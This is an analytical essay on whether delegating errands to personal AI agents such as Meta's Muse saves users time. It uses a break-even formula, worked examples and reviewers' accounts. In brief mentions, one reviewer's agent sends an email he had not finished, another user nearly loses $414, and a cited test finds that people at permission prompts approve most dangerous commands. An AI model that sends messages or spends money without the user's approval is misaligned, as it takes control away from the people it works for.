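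But ShellBench can't settle the question, because its tasks come from requests that people had already made to an assistant. It probably includes few or no errands that people would never hand over, such as moving their savings. A better test would offer some users a guarantee against financial loss and compare what they delegate with what users without the guarantee delegate. If the guarantee barely changed how often people delegated payments and purchases, fear of losing money would be a poor explanation for why they do those errands themselves.

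## What delegating costs the user

Even if an agent stays within safe limits, its user still has to describe the errand, check the result and fix whatever went wrong. Delegating saves time only if all of this takes less time than doing the errand without the agent.

### The break-even calculation

An errand is worth delegating if

s + k + f × R < T

Here s is the time to specify the errand, k is the time to check the result, f is the chance that the agent fails, R is the time to repair a failure, and T is the time the errand takes by hand. All the times are minutes of the user's attention. If an agent spends ten minutes clicking through a website while the user cooks, those minutes don't count, but the time the user spends answering its questions does.

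Suppose an errand takes 20 minutes by hand. Delegating it takes 2 minutes to specify and 5 to check, and the agent fails 40% of the time. If a repair takes 20 minutes, the user spends an average of 2 + 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 15 minutes and saves 5. If a repair takes 35 minutes, the average rises to 21, one minute longer than doing the errand by hand. The user breaks even when a repair takes 32.5 minutes.

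Fixing an agent's mistake can easily take longer than the original errand, because the user may have to undo the agent's work first. After a wrong dinner booking, the user might have to cancel the table, ask for the deposit back and write to friends who already have the wrong time.

The 40% is close to the failure rate of the best models in ShellBench, but many of those failures would be quick to repair. When an agent sent Zainab to the right restaurant but left out its sources, asking for them would have taken her a minute. A pass rate gives f but not R, so it can't show on its own whether an agent saves time.

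Delegating can also involve a one-time setup and a monthly fee. If connecting accounts and learning to use the agent takes an hour, a user who saves 5 minutes per errand needs 12 errands to recover that time. If the user values an hour at $30, a $20 monthly subscription requires another eight errands each month to break even.

### Errors that nobody notices

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only a share d of them, and each failure it misses costs the user L minutes later, the expected time becomes

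s + k + f × (d × R + (1 − d) × L)

Suppose a missed error wastes two hours, perhaps because the user turns up at the airport on the wrong day, and repairing a caught error takes 20 minutes. Delegating the same 20-minute errand then takes the user an average of 19 minutes if their check catches 90% of failures. If it catches 80%, the average is 23 minutes, which is longer than doing the errand themselves. Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which paid testers refused fewer than 14% of dangerous commands, suggests that hurried checks can catch a far smaller share than either.

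Skipping the check would be a mistake with an agent this unreliable, since the average time would rise to 50 minutes. But if the check takes 5 minutes and catches 90% of failures, it stops being worthwhile once the agent fails less than about 5.6% of the time. At a failure rate of 2%, the user would spend 7.6 minutes with the check and 4.4 without it. Much of the benefit of a very reliable agent would therefore come from not having to check its work, but in this example an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is still worth checking.

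### Which errands suit an agent

The table applies the simpler formula to five errands, with a 40% failure rate for each. The times, in minutes, are invented. The last column gives the failure rate at which delegating would stop saving time.

| Errand | By hand | Specify | Check | Repair | Delegated, on average | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting on hold with an insurer | 30 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 16 | 87% |
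| Comparing insurance quotes | 90 | 5 | 25 | 80 | 62 | 75% |
| Preparing a tax return | 180 | 10 | 120 | 150 | 190 | 33% |
| Booking a table | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 30% |
| Emailing a date to six friends | 4 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 10% |

A long phone call suits an agent better than a tax return, a table booking or an email, because delegating it saves the user a lot of time, the user knows at once whether it worked, and a failed call does no damage. A tax return takes even longer by hand, but checking it means going through most of the same documents. Booking a table is so quick that delegating it saves little time, and an email is hard to take back.

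The result is similar for short errands on real websites. A typical ClawBench task took people about four and a half minutes. Even if specifying the task and checking the result took only three minutes in total, and the user redid failed tasks by hand, the agent would have to fail less than a third of the time to save the user time, but the best model in the spring of 2026 failed two-thirds of the time.

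Delegating longer tasks can save time even at higher failure rates. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 96 minutes, and the best model in June left 79% of them incomplete. If a user spent 5 minutes specifying such a task and 20 checking it, delegating would still save time as long as repairing a failed attempt took less than 89 minutes on average. That is possible when most of the work is usable, but much less likely when the user has to search a long expense claim for one wrong allowance, which may take more than 20 minutes to find.

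### Who uses personal agents, and for what

The largest published usage figures come from Meta's earnings call on 21 October 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent since 8 September. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

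People who set up an agent don't necessarily keep using it. Osmonbekov reports that a quarter of these people use Muse daily, but in an abridged Chinese translation of the call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says that about 25% use it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million people a day. They could be the same people every day, with everyone else having given up, or all 10 million could be using it about every fourth day. Muse was also only six weeks old, and many users were still trying it for the first time.

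Zuckerberg said Muse's retention, the share of people who keep using it, was more than twice what Meta's text-based social network Threads had at its start. He gave no percentage. He also said that retention improves the longer people have used Muse, but this would happen with almost any product because people who dislike it tend to leave early.

卜, in *Meta Muse爆红后遇留存瓶颈*, reports a less favourable outside estimate from Nick Jones, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, shortly after the launch. Third-party data showed over 5.6 million downloads, but people opened Muse less often than ChatGPT, Google, Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook. Jones concluded that using Muse had not yet become a habit. This comparison puts an agent at a disadvantage, however, because someone who hands over three errands a week and gets them back finished has little reason to open the app as often as a messaging service.

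According to the translated call, more than a quarter of Muse's users use it for shopping-related tasks, which may include comparing products without buying. Other common uses are personal productivity and work with connected email and calendars. The $200 average includes travel, so a few flights and hotels may account for much of it.

Shopping fits the break-even formula fairly well. Comparing products can take an hour, the user can check the item and price in a minute, and many shops accept returns. But Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The company would then earn money from purchases whether or not Muse saves the user time, so a careful shopper may also want to look for better offers elsewhere, which takes much longer than checking the price.

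### What individual users report

Reviewers' most convincing successes are the kind of errand worth delegating under the formula. In *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent*, a review for The New York Times, Tan (2026) describes asking Muse to contact a dental insurer. The agent phoned the company, gave Tan's member number, answered a security question and waited on hold. Ten minutes into the call, it put Tan through to a representative. If it had failed, Tan could have made the call himself and lost little. In two weeks of constant use, Tan also had Muse order groceries, schedule meetings and choose fantasy football line-ups, and he called it the most useful AI app he had ever used.

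Bhatia used Instinct for longer, about a month. It tracked flight prices, collected insurance quotes and contacted airlines about missing loyalty points. It also helped him make an interactive wedding invitation that no vendor he had approached could produce within his budget. He was surprised by how well it handled most of the complicated tasks, but it also sent the email he hadn't finished. Lance Ulanoff's enthusiastic TechRadar review, which covered work and holiday planning, appeared less than three weeks after Muse launched.

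In *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, Brown reports nearly losing money through the same agent that impressed Tan. A $414 loss would cancel the savings from about 166 errands for someone who saves 5 minutes per errand and values an hour at $30.

In the New Yorker essay *My Weekend with an A.I. Agent*, Brady Brickner-Wood argues that agents are best at optimising processes that companies had recently presented as fully optimised. If so, agents will save users little effort on many errands, such as reordering groceries in an app, which can already take only a few taps.

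An agent can also create errands. In the personal essay *My AI agent is making me lamer*, Desai (2026) describes an almost empty inbox and no missed messages. She had expected to spend the saved time on things she loved, but found herself in front of the television at 10 p.m., asking the agent what discount she could get. Each request may have been quicker than searching by hand, but she might not have searched at all without the agent.

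These are individual experiences, and reviewers differ from ordinary users. They choose which errands to try, and testing the agent is part of their job, so they don't lose the hour they spend setting it up. None of these accounts says how long the same errands take by hand, and Meta's figures cover activity and spending, so neither the accounts nor the figures can establish how much time an agent saves.

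To measure whether delegating saves time, researchers could run a controlled study in which people list their errands for the week and a random selection goes to the agent. They would have to time the specifying, checking and repairing, and follow up a few weeks later to look for errors that participants had missed. Without the follow-up, the participants who checked least carefully would appear to save the most time.

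### Is a fallible agent already worth having?

Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse had already shown it meets a real demand, and the favourable reviews support that view. Optimists argue that an agent doesn't have to be dependable to be useful, because people can choose what to delegate and deal with the failures themselves.

The formula supports this for many errands. In the 20-minute example with a 20-minute repair, an agent that fails 40% of the time still saves a quarter of the user's time. It would save time at any failure rate below 65%.

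Users can do better than the average by learning which errands their agent handles well. GPT-6 Astra's results in ShellBench imply that the next attempt succeeded about 86% of the time after one success at a task. At a failure rate of 14%, the 20-minute errand takes 9.8 minutes on average with the shorter repair and 11.9 with the longer one, so delegating saves time even in the case where it previously took longer. However, real errands vary more from week to week than ShellBench's repeated tasks, and the user has to judge correctly whether the first attempt worked.

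The optimists' argument is even stronger for errands that people would otherwise never do, which Bhatia says made up much of what he delegated. T is the wrong comparison for these errands because the user wasn't going to spend that time. Suppose some missing airline points are worth $40, claiming them takes 45 minutes, and the user values an hour at $60. Claiming them by hand would take $45 of time, so the user doesn't bother. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time recovers $24 on average and takes perhaps 5 minutes of the user's attention, worth $5. If a failed claim costs nothing, the user gains $19 on average.

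But the argument holds only if failures are easy to notice and take up little of the user's time. If each missed failure takes up two hours, a check that misses one in five is enough to make delegating the 20-minute errand slower than doing it by hand. A user who chooses errands carefully also still does many of the short and delicate ones by hand, including several for the dinner with friends. An agent could usefully compare restaurants and read old messages for dietary restrictions, while the user presses "book" and writes to the friends, which together take less than ten minutes.
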